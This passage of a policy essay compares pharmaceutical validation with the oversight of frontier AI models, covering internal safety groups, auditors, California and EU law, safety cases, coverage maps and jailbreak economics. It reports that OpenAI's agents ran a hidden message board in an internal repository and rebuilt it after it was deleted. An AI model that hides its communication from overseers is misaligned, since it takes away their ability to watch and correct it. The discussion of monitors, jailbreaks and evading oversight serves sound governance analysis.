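A company that sets itself a limit like this can also waive it, and may be tempted to when a competitor releases a better model. Drug makers face similar pressure when a batch fails and pharmacies are waiting for it, but the law gives several people the power to stop the sale.

### Where drug validation gets its force

The FDA recommends the three-stage method, but the law doesn't require it. In its 2011 guidance, the FDA explains that "should" marks a recommendation, and that a company can take another approach if it satisfies the statute and the regulations. But the statute's definition of adulteration covers manufacturing methods, so prosecutors can prove adulteration by showing that the company made the tablets badly, even if they find no weak or dirty tablet.

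The regulations require a company to have written procedures designed to give the drug its stated identity, strength, quality and purity. Its samples must represent the batch, its sampling plan must give statistical confidence, and each batch must meet specifications the company set beforehand.

The quality unit applies these rules inside the factory. The regulations give it the authority to approve or reject ingredients, procedures and finished batches, and require the company to put the unit's duties in writing. Its members are still employees, and a chief executive can pressure them. But an executive who ships a batch the unit rejected leaves a record of it. FDA inspectors can also examine the company's validation work, and the agency can refuse to approve a new drug if the manufacturing methods are inadequate.

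### Who checks a frontier model

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is its closest equivalent to a drug maker's quality unit. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the group recommends safeguards, company leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A drug maker's quality unit has more power, since it can reject a batch itself. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August. By November, the company required a review each time a model moved from research to staff use, and again from staff use to release.

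Government testers have found serious weaknesses in safeguards, but they work by agreement with the companies. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a US scheme, set up under an executive order of 2 June, that lets companies submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

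Private reviewers also depend on the company's cooperation. METR could criticise Anthropic's monitoring in October because Anthropic had shown it material that was left out of the public version. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to take METR's word for its conclusion. In September, Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and evaluators have since begun working there.

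*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the first, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

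In September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House that resembles the drug industry's arrangement on paper. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes part of its terms as "police yourselves".

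### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved.

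If a large developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore attaches consequences to a company's methods, as drug law does. But it doesn't require a monitor or specify a miss rate. If a developer promised only "appropriate safeguards", it would be hard to show that it had broken its promise. The maximum penalty per violation is also less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the law's heaviest duties.

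The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The provider must test such a model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) matches the company's practices to both laws. It covers models released to the public and, in some cases, risks from internally used models that might get around oversight.

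| Who checks | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own safety group | Nearly everything | Whatever its leadership agrees to stop |
| US and UK government testers | What the company submits | Nothing |
| METR and embedded evaluators | What the company shares | Nothing, though they can publish an opinion |
| California's attorney general | Published frameworks and reports, and more in a lawsuit | Nothing before release, but can seek penalties |
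| European Commission | Documents and, on request, the model | Continued sale in the EU |

As of early December 2026, no law in the United States or the EU appears to require a company to get outside approval before releasing a frontier model. The US government forced Fable 5 offline in June, but it had to use export controls, which set no standard for the safeguards to meet.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

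In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how quickly AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of development.

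Deutscher (2026) describes some of the proposed rules in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started developing a new model or deployed one internally. A federal agency or a licensed private auditor would check their work, and the government would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

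That wait would leave room for the five-week qualification sketched earlier, although it applies to research use, not public release. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using the model for research on future capabilities. Two weeks is enough for automated red-teaming but not for a month of shadow deployment.

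David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large companies can absorb such fixed costs, while firms making small custom models can't. Simple arithmetic supports his argument about costs. A $5 million audit would take 1% of annual revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 50% at one that earns $10 million.

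In October, Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model, a threshold ten times lower than California's. Because computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold applies to smaller firms each year.

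A revenue test like California's would answer much of this objection. But it would miss some dangerous models, because a small company can release one that anybody can download and modify. Validating a monitor does little good for such models anyway, because users who run them on their own computers can leave the monitor out. Sacks is also right that Anthropic would find the law easier to meet than its rivals, because it has already adopted several of the practices. This gives the company a motive to propose the rules, but doesn't show that the rules are bad.

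Congress has other proposals to consider, including a bipartisan House bill from July that proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). OpenAI says it wants mandatory national rules based on capability, and it supports California bills on independent safety assessment and standards for auditors. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject in September.

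An agency with the power to block releases also needs enough staff to evaluate models on time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If each evaluation took 30 days and five developers each released a model every 11 weeks, as Anthropic did between June and November, CAISI would have about two evaluations open at a time. If all five matched Google's recent pace of a model every 12 days, it would have about 12. An agency staffed for two evaluations at a time would then miss most of its deadlines, and the models would go out unevaluated.

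### Safety cases

Whoever checks the evidence needs it in a form that they can question. Engineers in nuclear power, railways and offshore oil have long used safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A short one for a monitor might look like this:

- Claim: this model won't give a novice enough help to build a biological weapon.
- Argument: a novice would need dozens of answers, each jailbreak is expensive to find, and the company fixes known jailbreaks within days.
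- Evidence: experts' estimates of the help a novice needs, 2,000 hours of red-teaming, and records of past repairs.
- Known doubts: someone may keep a jailbreak secret, and a better model may need fewer questions.

The known doubts are easy to neglect, but a reviewer should probably read them first. The claim depends on all three parts of the argument. If the company is 90% sure of each part, and the parts are independent, it should be only about 73% sure that all three hold.

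Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 allowed general release only after a corporate governance body had judged the safety case adequate. OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026. Each company makes its own safety case and decides whether it is adequate.

A validation protocol fixes the tests and pass marks before anyone knows the results, but it needn't include an argument for why passing would make the public safe. A safety case must include that argument, but its writer usually knows which conclusion the company wants and may already have the results. The two work better together, so a developer could write the safety case first, use it to choose the tests, put those tests into a protocol, and report the outcome in the safety case whether or not it supports the argument.

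### Coverage maps from chips and cars

Neither document shows very clearly which situations were not tested. Chip designers have faced this problem for decades, because a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, too many to test. They list the ways situations can differ, divide the combinations into "buckets", and record which buckets their tests have reached. Companies that test self-driving cars do the same with weather, traffic and manoeuvres.

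In August 2026, Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"*, a blog post by an engineer who helped invent this method, proposed using it on frontier models. For a monitor, combining eight kinds of harm, six styles of disguise, five languages and four products would make 960 buckets. Anthropic's 10,000 test examples of May 2025 all came from biology questions, so they could have reached at most 120 buckets, leaving at least 840 empty despite the 99.7% result.

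The method also covers checks that don't exist yet. According to the post, OpenAI's agents ran a hidden message board inside an internal software repository from early May. OpenAI wiped it in July without knowing it was there, and the agents rebuilt it within days. The problem was a missing check rather than a lenient one, since no monitor checked for such a thing. Deleting the board would have fixed only that one fault. The post recommends adding communication between agents to the map as a new dimension, which would lead to tests of other channels agents might use.

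It also recommends testing the model without its guard, the guard on recorded violations, and then the two together. A guard that catches everything can hide a decline in the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's published jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra covered only the model without its guard.

The map is seriously limited because it includes only the dimensions someone thought of, and an attacker will look for one that is missing. According to the post, defending against an advanced model that already has bad goals is extremely hard, and closer to security work than to ordinary safety testing. Coverage is more useful for a mostly well-behaved model that might fail in unusual situations.

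| Fault | What would be most likely to expose it |
|---|---|
| The developer lowered the pass mark after a bad result | The protocol |
| The monitor passed every test, but a new model's answers are far more useful to attackers | The safety case |
| Nobody tried attacks in Portuguese on the coding product | The coverage map |
| The company left failed runs out of all three | An inspector with access to the raw records |

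### Do such documents claim too much?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that documents like these can suggest an understanding nobody has. They wrote it for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. They reviewed the frameworks of five developers and found that none stated how much remaining risk was acceptable or provided for estimating probabilities. They also inserted words they thought the companies had left out, such as "we believe" where Anthropic wrote that a standard was appropriate for its current models.

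They complain mainly that the companies treat their list of foreseeable dangers as complete, while mature industries assume that they have missed something. They point out that even when a defence protects 99% of the possible routes, an adversary can reduce its success rate to 1%. A 99.9% block rate on a fixed set of attacks has the same problem.

The frameworks they reviewed date from early 2025 or before, and some of their criticism is now out of date. They wrote that protections against jailbreaks tend to fail within days or minutes of release. Some later classifiers withstood hundreds of hours of testing, though British government testers still got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours. Their point about probabilities holds up better. A developer can now put an upper bound on the miss rate for a given set of attacks, but not on the risk from attacks that nobody has imagined. They would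 want an estimate of that risk too, even a guess, to be updated as knowledge improves. Readers could easily mistake a guess printed beside a measured rate for a measurement, so the document would have to label each one.

Defenders of written protocols can reply that a form with an empty row at least shows the gap. If a protocol requires the monitor's miss rate for deliberate, hidden misbehaviour by a model, the developer has to write "not measured". Collman and colleagues similarly want assessments to show high uncertainty where understanding is poor. But a drug maker with an incomplete protocol normally can't sell the batch, while an AI developer can publish the gap and release the model the same day. The objection seems to me stronger than the reply until somebody can refuse a release because of an empty row.

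### Paperwork and slower repairs

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Making three validation batches became such an exercise for many drug companies. Suppose half of all monitors are good, and a checkbox audit passes 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. A pass raises the chance that a monitor is good from 50% to only 51%. If the audit passed just 20% of the bad ones, a pass would raise that chance to 83%.

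Nobody can tell these two audits apart by reading the certificates. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Such a body could send auditors files with known faults and publish how many of the faults they caught.

Approval also delays fixes, which gives attackers more time to use each jailbreak. In the earlier example, an attack cost an amateur $1.56 million if the developer fixed each jailbreak within a day. If collecting signatures adds four days to each fix, the amateur needs 12 jailbreaks instead of 60, and the cost falls by 80% to $312,000.

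US drug rules have a partial solution. A company must wait for the FDA's permission to make many changes, but it can strengthen a warning on a label or add a test to a specification as soon as the FDA receives its notice. Similarly, a developer could deploy a new classifier immediately if it kept the old one running and blocked anything that either flagged. The pair couldn't miss anything that the old classifier would have caught. Running both would use more computing and refuse more innocent users, so the quality unit would need a deadline, perhaps a week, to approve the new classifier for use on its own or send it back.
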